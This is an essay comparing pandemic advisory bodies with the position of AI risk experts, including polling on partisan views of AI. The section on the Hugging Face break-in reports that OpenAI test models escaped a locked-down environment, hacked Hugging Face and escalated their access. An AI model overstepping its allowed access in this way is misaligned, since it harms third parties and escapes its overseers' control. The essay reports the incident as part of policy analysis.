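The White House Coronavirus Task Force did not separate advice from decisions. According to *Bespoke scapegoats* (Koppl, Pronin and colleagues, 2023), it had a chair, a coordinator who reported to the president, and 23 experts from the White House and government agencies. Vice President Mike Pence led the task force from late February. Every member worked for the federal government, so the law that requires outside advisory committees to meet in public did not apply.

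This design had one advantage. Experts on the virus met every day for several weeks with the people who could close a border or buy ventilators. No British scientist had that kind of access through SAGE.

The disadvantage was that the task force mattered only as long as the president wanted it to. In early May 2020, Trump proposed winding it down in favor of a group focused on reopening the economy. After objections, he said it would continue "indefinitely", but by the end of the month it was meeting once a week. In August, Trump brought in Scott Atlas, a radiologist who opposed many of the restrictions that Fauci and Birx supported. He could add a member he preferred instead of abolishing the task force or rebutting its advice.

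The task force published no regular minutes, so disagreements inside it came out through leaks and interviews. In July 2020, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained an unpublished report prepared for the task force that placed 18 states in a "red zone" for new cases and suggested stricter measures than many of them had. Governors had access to such reports, but residents had to rely on leaks to journalists to learn whether their governor was ignoring federal scientists.

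The task force also put officials and politicians on the same stage. When the president contradicted a scientist at a briefing, viewers had to choose whom to believe, and many chose by party. Fauci could stay silent or correct his boss on television, and either would have lost him the trust of part of the audience.

### Sweden's Public Health Agency

Of the six countries that Koppl and colleagues studied, only Sweden had a government that created no temporary scientific body. It relied on the Public Health Agency, a permanent authority with its own experts. Swedish ministers may not tell an agency how to decide an individual case, so agencies have more independence than their American counterparts. In the first months, the government followed the agency's advice closely. Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, explained the policy at frequent briefings, so it was clear whose advice the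 government was following.

That clarity made it easy to hold the agency to account, but the design left the government without an organized second opinion. In April 2020, 22 Swedish researchers attacked the agency's strategy in a national newspaper article and asked politicians to intervene. They had no formal channel for dissent, so they had to begin by confronting the agency in public.

In February 2022, Sweden's official commission supported the choice to rely mainly on voluntary measures but found the early response too slow and weak. It also criticized the government for depending too heavily on one agency whose director-general alone was ultimately responsible for its assessments. Sweden had far more excess deaths than Norway or Finland in 2020, but among the fewest in Europe over 2020 and 2021 together. Defenders and critics of the agency's independence can each cite one of these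 comparisons, but neither separates the effect of the agency's design from the effect of the policy it chose.

### ACIP's open meetings

On paper, ACIP had the best procedures of the four. Anyone could watch its meetings, see its data and find out how each member voted. In late 2020, this openness corrected a serious mistake. The committee's preliminary plan for the first vaccines placed essential workers ahead of older people. According to Pamuk, the committee reasoned that essential workers included a larger share of racial minorities, whose communities had suffered most, while older Americans were disproportionately white. It accepted that this order would lead to more deaths but called the difference "minimal".

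Critics found from the published figures that the difference amounted to thousands of deaths. Many of those deaths would have been among elderly people of color, so the plan would have harmed some of the people it was meant to help. The committee soon moved people aged 75 and over up the list. Several states used its data and reasoning to work out their own priorities. A closed committee might have reached the same first answer, but outsiders would have learned about it only after the plan was final.

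Open votes also show who is responsible for a decision. In September 2021, ACIP voted nine to six against recommending booster shots for people with high-risk jobs. Rochelle Walensky, the CDC director, recommended them anyway, and because the vote was public, people could see that the decision was hers.

### What happened after the dismissals

In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He accused the committee of conflicts of interest and of approving almost any vaccine. Members already had to disclose their interests and sit out votes those interests affected, so addressing conflicts did not require removing everyone. The replacements included several critics of COVID-19 vaccination policy, and Martin Kulldorff, a co-author of the Great Barrington Declaration, became chair. Later that summer, officials barred medical societies from the working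 groups that prepare the committee's votes.

Changing the membership soon changed the recommendations. The new committee voted to weaken the advice on COVID-19 shots and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. These votes matter because American law ties much insurance coverage, and a federal program of free vaccines for children, to the committee's recommendations. In January 2026, the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. According to Techdirt, a technology blog sharply critical of Kennedy, there was no sign that even the new committee had asked for this.

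The American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Public Health Association and other medical groups sued, relying partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken this rule and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. He blocked 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and stopped the CDC's cuts to the childhood schedule (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

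The administration appealed only the part about the 13 appointees. At a hearing on October 6, its lawyer argued that the order had left ACIP without enough members to act, and that any new members might need a court's approval. David Barron, the chief judge of the appeals court, said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. By then ACIP had not met since the March ruling and had canceled two meetings, so it could not make recommendations on that season's flu shots.

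The balance rule did some good, but the new committee worked for about nine months before a judge stopped it. A court can also block a bad committee more easily than it can supply a good one. And people can disagree about what "balanced" means. Kennedy's supporters could argue that a panel made up entirely of people who favor vaccines is unbalanced, and that adding skeptics corrects it. Judge Murphy focused on expertise, reasoning that a committee on vaccines needs people who know about vaccines. That is a sensible reading, but a judge more sympathetic to Kennedy might interpret the rule differently.

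States and medical societies began issuing their own vaccine advice before the courts ruled. In August 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics published a vaccine schedule that recommended COVID-19 shots for very young children after the CDC had stopped recommending them. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and several northeastern states did something similar. These groups gave doctors advice they could use while ACIP was in trouble. But a family's official vaccine advice now depends partly on which party runs its state, and a future health secretary who restores ACIP will have to persuade these states to rely on it again.

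### Can advice be neutral and useful?

Pamuk's paradox of scientific advice is that people expect a committee to be both neutral about values and useful to a government, and these aims conflict. For example, suppose scientists think there is a probability p that masks slow the virus. Recommending masks brings a benefit B if they work and a harm H, mainly a shortage for nurses, if they don't. The expected benefit is greater than the expected harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or p is greater than H/(B + H). The scientists should therefore be more than 50% sure before they recommend masks if the benefit and harm are equally large, but only more than 10% sure if the benefit is nine times the harm.

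Scientists can estimate p, but B and C depend partly on how people weigh different harms. If a committee reports only p, a minister who doesn't understand the evidence still has to decide what to do. Cautious committees that report only well-supported findings can also leave out an unlikely disaster that the minister would have wanted to prevent.

One reply is that scientists should use the public's values when they make these choices. Pamuk objects that people haven't yet agreed on those values when a problem is new, and that a small group of highly educated people can't stand in for everyone else. She proposes that committees let the public see the choices by publishing a majority opinion and written dissents, as the U.S. Supreme Court does. In early 2020, a dissent could have argued that it was safer to overstate the value of masks than to understate it. The reversal in April would then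 have looked like a move from one reasonable position to another.

One objection to publishing dissents is that politicians will pick whichever opinion suits them. Pamuk replies that this is a worry only if the consensus is usually right and politicians are usually acting in bad faith, and that the swine flu program of 1976 began with a false consensus. The White House task force published no dissents, yet Trump still found an advisor who agreed with him, which supports her reply. It's harder to answer the objection that a signed dissent gives angry people another person to attack. After the threats of the pandemic, some scientists would prefer to sign nothing. Committees could publish dissents without names, but readers would then find it harder to judge who was making the argument.

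Pamuk found no official committee that published written dissents during the pandemic, so her proposal for them is untested. The best evidence for it is indirect. ACIP's openness improved its vaccine plan, and reporting uncertainty in numbers reduces trust only slightly.

### Committees as scapegoats

Koppl and colleagues offer a less flattering account of why governments set up temporary committees. They start from research on blame, according to which voters notice losses more than gains, so politicians care more about avoiding blame than getting credit. In a long national crisis, a national government can't plausibly blame local officials, because people expect the national government to act. It can blame experts, but independent experts may limit what it can do and publicly blame it in return.

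A temporary committee solves both problems. Ministers can choose members who agree with them and replace the committee if it becomes awkward. Because the committee is official, the public can easily identify it and hold it responsible. Koppl and colleagues tested this idea against the experience of Italy, Poland, Sweden, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States. They conclude that temporary scientific bodies were mainly political devices, and that this explains their narrow membership.

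British ministers did present SAGE as the source of unpopular rules, which fits the theory. But the theory fits the two most prominent bodies badly. SAGE was already established, and Vallance, not a politician, called its first pandemic meeting in January 2020, before there was any unpopular policy to excuse. He and Whitty also chose its members, and its narrowness, which Koppl and colleagues attribute to political control, came from their recruiting within their own networks. The White House task force consisted of officials, so the president could hardly claim to be obeying an outside authority.

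Temporary experts can also publicly oppose the government. In January 2022, 13 of the 17 members of Poland's Medical Council resigned in protest because the government was ignoring their advice. Governments had a legitimate reason to bring in outsiders, because permanent agencies were often too small. Public Health England had a budget of £287 million in the year before the pandemic, and the government later allocated £37 billion to its testing and tracing program.

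Koppl and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and six countries are too few to show how common the motive was. But scientists can become scapegoats without anyone planning it. Ministers who set up SAGE's reporting lines in good faith still found it convenient to stand beside scientists when announcing a lockdown. The best protection against scapegoating was publishing advice soon enough for people to compare it with the decision, as they could with the circuit-breaker minutes.

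They propose that legislatures vet the members of such committees to broaden the range of views. Vetting that required votes from both parties would have made it harder for Kennedy to replace ACIP's members. If a simple majority were enough, the party in power could approve its own choices, and members would start out associated with a partisan vote.

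## Is AI risk a partisan issue yet?

American party leaders have begun to disagree openly about AI risk, but their voters still agree on most poll questions about it. We don't know whether trust in AI risk experts has split by party, because the best survey on the subject ended in February 2025, before the disagreement became prominent. During the pandemic, party leaders disagreed about the virus first, then voters did, and trust in scientists split months later.

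### Worry among voters

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew figures that a blog reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By June 2025 the parties were about even, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned. That October, University of Wisconsin-Madison researchers surveyed 2,519 adults and found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The gap between age groups was much larger, with 57% of those aged 18 to 25 and 44% of those 65 and over holding that view.

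In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Around the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought the same.

In September, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked adults about the pace of AI development. Fortune's reprint of the AP's story, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), reports that 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The center's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), stresses how widely people share the concern, but the party figures in the Fortune article are less reassuring. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with only about half of Republicans.

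The partisan gap was 5 points in the YouGov poll and about 25 in the AP-NORC poll four months later, but the two polls are not quite comparable. AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its respondents, which leaves almost no room for "not sure". That can't explain AP-NORC's lower Republican figure, because making unsure people pick another answer can only raise the share who say "too fast". Either Republicans became less worried over the summer or the two samples differ a good deal. President Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax on September 14, which fits the first explanation, though AP-NORC may have done some of its interviews before then.

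Another poll found a smaller partisan gap. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary that names no pollster, reports that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The poll covered 1,007 likely voters who answered online on September 15 and 16, just after Trump's posts. The two results are compatible, since a Republican can want safety first and still think the present pace is fine, but they show how much the size of the gap depends on the question.

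| Question | When | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51 | 50 | *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* |
| AI very or extremely risky for society | October 2025 | 49 | 47 | Eom and colleagues |
| AI advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71 | 66 | YouGov |
| Safety matters more than innovation | September 2026 | 80 | 73 | *Trump and AI* |
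| AI developing too fast | September 2026 | about 75 | about 50 | Fortune |

Questions about regulation produce larger gaps between the parties, but they partly measure what people think of the government in power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that in June and July 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said it had done too much. The parties differed because 31% of Republicans thought the amount was about right, compared with 12% of Democrats. The shares saying too little were up slightly from 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in February and March, though changes that small may be due to chance.

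In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), those shares were 61% and 74%. Democrats had become the more skeptical party, most likely because they did not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI. Pew found the same reversal when it asked whether the country was losing ground in science.

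The change of president doesn't explain everything. Pew also asked how much confidence people had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The parties were a point apart in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence. Axios reports a similar change in the Axios Harris survey of company reputations, where OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Age may explain some of this, since young people worry more about entry-level jobs and lean Democratic.

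### What happens when the question mentions China

Pollsters get different answers when they remind people that slowing AI development might help China, and the differences seem to depend on how clearly the question states that drawback.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development to manage risks over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The question did not say that being careful would mean losing to China. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still did, and that more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them.

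In September, a Politico poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow AI development, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the danger. Respondents were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

Support for caution therefore went from 80% to a majority to an even split as the questions made its drawbacks plainer. The polls were also taken at different times with different samples, so the change can't be attributed to wording alone. A proper test would split one sample at random and ask each half a different version. AP-NORC's figures suggest that the parties are most likely to split over competition with China. Most Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but Republicans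 gave more weight to competing with China. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first. However, six in ten Democrats favored coordinating AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. AI risk experts who propose an international treaty will therefore meet more partisan resistance than those who propose domestic safety tests.

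Naming a politician also matters. In May 2026, Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters for ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI rules. In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% supported a plan for government testing of advanced models that was described as Trump's. But 71% wanted the law to require independent testing when the question mentioned no politician, so Trump's name can't account for most of the support. Some of the other questions are close to worthless. One offered a choice of two kinds of government review or "neither", and 91% picked one of the reviews.

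### Trust in AI scientists

Americans overall have a lower opinion of AI scientists than of other scientists, so trust in AI scientists is hard to compare with trust in scientists before the pandemic. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) analyzed surveys that the Annenberg center ran between 2023 and 2025, each with more than 1,500 adults. Respondents rated thirteen statements from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a better opinion. The statements covered whether the scientists were credible, unbiased and prudent, whether they corrected their mistakes, and whether their work did good.

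AI scientists scored lower overall than climate scientists or scientists in general. They were slightly behind scientists in general on competence (3.65 against 3.91 in 2025), and further behind on trustworthiness (2.97 against 3.56) and sharing the respondent's values (2.67 against 3.19). People often credit experts' knowledge but doubt their motives, but AI scientists fell below the midpoint of the scale on both trustworthiness and shared values. Their lowest score, 2.33, was for avoiding unintended consequences.

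These ratings were much less related to political ideology than ratings of other scientists were. The table shows the gap between liberals' and conservatives' average scores, and the share of variation between individuals that ideology accounts for.

| Field | Year | Liberal–conservative gap (points) | Variation explained by ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science | 2023 | 1.32 | 31% |
| Science in general | 2024 | 0.85 | 20% |
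| Science in general | 2025 | 0.85 | 17% |
| AI science | 2024 | 0.48 | 7% |
| AI science | 2025 | 0.28 | 2% |

Liberals had a better opinion of scientists than conservatives did in every field, but for AI the gap was small and shrinking. After controlling for ideology, people who got more of their news from Fox News thought worse of climate scientists, but by 2025 there was no detectable link between getting news from Fox and views of AI scientists. Walter and colleagues conclude that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least yet."

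That was a fair conclusion in early 2025, but it is a weaker guide to the present. The last survey took place a month after Trump returned to office, about a year and a half before he began attacking AI warnings. The study also measured ideology rather than party, though the two overlap heavily.

A harder problem is that respondents may have had different people in mind, because "AI scientists" covers both those who build AI models and those who warn about them. Someone who fears AI might give AI scientists a low score for building it, while someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated might give them a low score for spreading those fears. Liberals and conservatives could therefore give similar scores for opposite reasons, which would make the partisan gap look smaller than the one AI risk experts would face.

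The Wisconsin survey, run in October 2025, only partly fills the gap. Eom and colleagues call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue", but add that the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. They don't report those trust levels by party, so readers can't tell whether the difference is larger than the one Pew has measured for years.

Company reputations are an indirect clue to whether AI risk has become partisan. Anthropic, the AI company most closely associated with safety warnings, infuriated the Trump administration in early 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the Axios Harris survey that May, its reputation still differed by only 1 point between the parties, and it ranked 15th overall while OpenAI ranked 68th. This suggests that the dispute had not turned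 Trump's voters against the company by then.

### What the leaders say and do

Trump has given the clearest elite cue so far. On September 14, 2026, after a week of alarming statements from people in the AI industry, he called those warnings a "sick conspiracy" in a series of posts and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump grouped the fears with the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change. The climate comparison matters most for experts because climate science divided liberals and conservatives more than any other field Walter and colleagues studied. Trump also attacked AI company leaders who wanted restraint and argued that a slowdown would waste the country's lead over China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had already attributed such warnings to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

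But Trump has not always sent this cue. In the spring he told Fox News that advanced AI needed some safeguards, and White House officials said he was considering government tests of models before release. His administration's actions after the September posts were closer to that position. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 9 the White House had set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December the group had given frontier AI companies until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. A Republican who follows the president closely could conclude either that the risk is a hoax or that the government is managing it.

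Trump's own voters seem undecided on AI. In the mid-September poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. A cue works best when other party leaders repeat it, and several prominent Republicans are not repeating Trump's. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a bill for an AI "kill switch", a way to shut a system down, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has a safety bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, also supports a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue".

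Hawley is a populist who distrusts large technology companies. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders distrusts them too and goes further, calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Even if the other 9% were all Republicans, most Republicans must have wanted guardrails.

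The proposals in Congress lean more clearly toward one party. Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it arrange tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
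| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The strongest of the three bills is the only one with a Republican sponsor. That is weak evidence of agreement between the parties, since one House member can't deliver a party's support, but it suggests that support for strict rules does not yet mark someone as a Democrat. The FRONTIER Act is less encouraging. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, began by working together on a draft law, which Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) presented as bipartisan in June. Obernolte also co-led the original FRONTIER Act but has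 not signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Hashim and colleagues point out that MONITOR would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. A Democratic senator and a Republican president can therefore want nearly the same procedure while describing the danger in opposite terms. This agreement may not last, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. If they send AI bills to a president who calls the risk a hoax, voters will get a much simpler partisan cue than they have had so far.

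Voters do not yet clearly trust either party more on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in September found that 42% trusted Republicans more on the issue and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes Democrats as lacking a common plan and notes that voters aged 18 to 29 preferred them by 32 points. If young people are both the most worried about AI and the most Democratic, a partisan gap in concern could grow simply because of who belongs to each party. Most voters also think that neither the administration nor Congress takes the risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

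### Britain and the European Union

Party conflict over AI risk looks milder in Europe, although less polling is available there. In Britain, a Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Labour government that followed kept it but renamed it the AI Security Institute. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* records rising concern in September 2026, but that rise does not show whether concern differs by party. In the European Union, the AI Act passed the European Parliament in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the main groups of the left and right. Their later disputes have been mostly about how much the rules cost European firms.

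### Comparing AI with April 2020

Large majorities of both parties trusted scientists in April 2020, so polls gave little warning of the partisan split that followed. It is somewhat reassuring that none of these polls on the pace, risks or regulation of AI found a partisan gap close to the 57 points that separated the parties over reopening the economy in May 2020. Republicans were also more worried about AI than Democrats until 2025, so they have no long-standing skepticism about AI risk for a leader to revive.

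In another respect, AI risk experts are worse off than pandemic scientists were. Nearly everyone had confidence in scientists when the pandemic began, while AI scientists already had mediocre ratings before Trump attacked the warnings about AI. A campaign against AI scientists would have less trust to destroy, but they would also have less trust to rely on when defending themselves.

Several signs would suggest that a split like the pandemic's had begun:

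- Republicans start to say that the government has done too much to regulate AI. Only 9% did in the summer of 2026, and growth in that answer would mean opposition to the rules themselves, not satisfaction with the president.
- The 42% of Republicans who were unsure about Trump's handling of AI move to his side.
- The same pollster asks the same question again and finds Republican worry falling while Democratic worry holds steady. Comparing one firm's poll with another's, as with YouGov and AP-NORC, can't settle this.
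- People who watch Fox News come to think worse of AI scientists than other people with the same ideology do, as they already do of climate scientists.
- Anthropic's reputation, which differed by 1 point between the parties in May 2026, falls among Republicans.
- Maloy withdraws from the SAFE AI Act, or Obernolte stays off the FRONTIER Act and no other Republican takes his place.

The most direct sign would be a partisan gap in trust in the people who warn about AI, but pollsters do not yet ask about this regularly. Pew asks whether scientists act in the public's best interests, and pollsters could ask the same about researchers who study AI's dangers and, separately, about those who build AI. Pew could trace the pandemic split because it had asked about scientists in January 2019, a year before the virus arrived. A comparable baseline for AI would require a survey before the new Congress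 and the president begin fighting over these bills.

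## How does the position of AI risk experts differ from that of pandemic advisors?

AI risk experts have almost no power over ordinary people's lives, so the public has less reason to resent them than it had to resent pandemic advisors. But they are easier to accuse of self-interest, because many of them work for the companies they warn about. Their warnings are also harder to prove right, because most of the harm they warn about has not happened.

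### Working for the companies they warn about

Fauci was a civil servant, and most of SAGE's scientists had university posts. Many of the best-known people who warn about advanced AI run or work for companies that build it. Dario Amodei, for example, is the chief executive of Anthropic. These experts know things outsiders can't, such as how a model behaved in tests before its release. They also stand to gain or lose money from what Congress does, which makes them more vulnerable to distrust than the pandemic's advisors were. In the experiment by Seyd and colleagues, people trusted scientists less for giving in to politicians. Giving in to an employer would probably reduce trust similarly, though nobody seems to have tested this.

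An employer can also restrict what experts say. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Experts at universities and nonprofits have more freedom, but critics question their funding sources.

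### No agreement on the size of the risk

In April 2020, epidemiologists disagreed about how deadly the virus was, but few doubted that it was killing people, and antibody surveys narrowed their estimates within months. Estimates of AI risk have not narrowed in the same way.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent, was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should not have produced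 a higher number. Different people answered the two versions, and the mismatch suggests many were reporting a loose impression. Opinions may also have changed since 2023, because AI has advanced a great deal.

Disagreement among AI risk experts leaves them more exposed to politicization than pandemic advisors were, since any politician can find a qualified researcher who agrees with them. But it also protects them from Macedo and Lee's strongest complaint about the pandemic, that experts treated reasonable dissent as disreputable, because that is harder to do in a field where experts disagree so openly.

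### Warnings without a death count

Pandemic advisors could point to daily deaths, and anyone could check their forecasts against the outcomes a few weeks later. A warning about a rare catastrophe is much harder to check. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% a year and another at 0.1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the first expert is right and about 99.5% if the second is. Someone who initially thought the two experts equally likely to be right should, after five such years, still give the first a 48% chance of being right.

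Most people would take five quiet years after a warning about AI as a sign of a false alarm, though those years would look the same if the warning had led to precautions that worked. AI risk experts are therefore more exposed to ridicule than pandemic advisors were. But visible evidence helped pandemic advisors less than one might expect, since Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the danger even while death counts were on the news every night.

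### The break-in at Hugging Face

One recent incident made the warnings more concrete. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked-down test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to download (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*). According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI was testing the models on an internal evaluation, ExploitGym, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models became "hyperfocused" on getting the test solution and went to extreme lengths to do so. Inside Hugging Face, the AI agent gained higher access rights and moved through the company's internal systems.

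OpenAI first treated the break-in as a security problem. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it later understood the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal-only research model and calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models.

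No one had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so this was a small real case of what experts mean by loss of control. It makes it harder to accuse them of describing science fiction. A skeptic can still answer that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and that the harm was limited. About eight weeks after the disclosure, President Trump still called the alarm about AI a hoax. The disclosure also made experts at AI companies easier to attack, since an opponent can now ask why anyone should take safety advice from the people whose models did this.

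### Little power, and costs that fall on firms

In 2020, a scientist's recommendation could help close a school the following week. No AI risk expert has that kind of influence, and the rules they propose would mostly cost AI companies money and slow their work. If hardship under pandemic restrictions explains part of the fall in trust in scientists, as Jamieson suggests, AI risk experts should avoid that part, which is the clearest way in which they are less exposed than pandemic advisors were.

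Pandemic advisors faced many angry citizens, while AI risk experts face fewer but better-funded opponents. A few rich companies have more reason to fight an AI rule than millions of people have to defend it. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Stricter proposals could also affect more of the public. A long pause in AI development might delay medical advances or shrink retirement savings invested in technology companies, which would make the position of AI risk experts more like Fauci's.

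### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, faces this accusation more than anyone else. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the plan regulatory capture. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

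According to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Sacks had already responded to Amodei's first call for a slowdown by asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The question is fair because nothing stops Anthropic from delaying its own models. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and the danger remains because the rivals carry on. That is a good argument for common limits on speed, but a weaker excuse for not taking steps that a company could take alone without much harm to its business, such as admitting outside evaluators.

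Sacks uses this charge to argue against the plan, but critics on the left use it to argue for rules that the companies don't write. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

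The charge of regulatory capture is easier to judge one rule at a time. Testing has a roughly fixed cost, so it favors large firms. A $10 million test takes 10% of annual revenue at a company with $100 million in revenue, but 0.1% at one with $10 billion. A compulsory wait before using a stronger model burdens the leading companies most, including Anthropic. When Sacks made an earlier attack in October 2025, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that spares companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. Such an exemption addresses much of the capture problem, but not the objection that a company shouldn't write its own rules.

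The accusation of regulatory capture is aimed at companies, and it doesn't apply in the same way to a university researcher who makes the same proposal as a company. Opponents often ignore this difference, so independent experts can lose credibility when an AI company publicly agrees with them.

### Billionaire funding

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was helping pay for AI policy staff in Washington. Its money went through a smaller nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Critics told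 Politico that the network was drawing attention away from the harm AI already does and favored policies that would help leading AI companies with ties to the foundation.

One reply is that outside money for congressional staff is normal. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and few people think a fellowship makes a chemist's advice worthless. The reply is weaker when one donor supports much of a field. Researchers whose field depends on a few foundations could fear crossing them, as medical researchers could fear crossing Collins at NIH.

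AI companies have made the funding charge too. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, partly to find out whether Musk was funding them. A lawyer for one of them, Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had brought the papers to his home and that Musk had nothing to do with the group's work. Small nonprofits can't easily afford a legal fight, so a subpoena can discourage them even if it turns up no evidence.

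### Partisan and foreign influence

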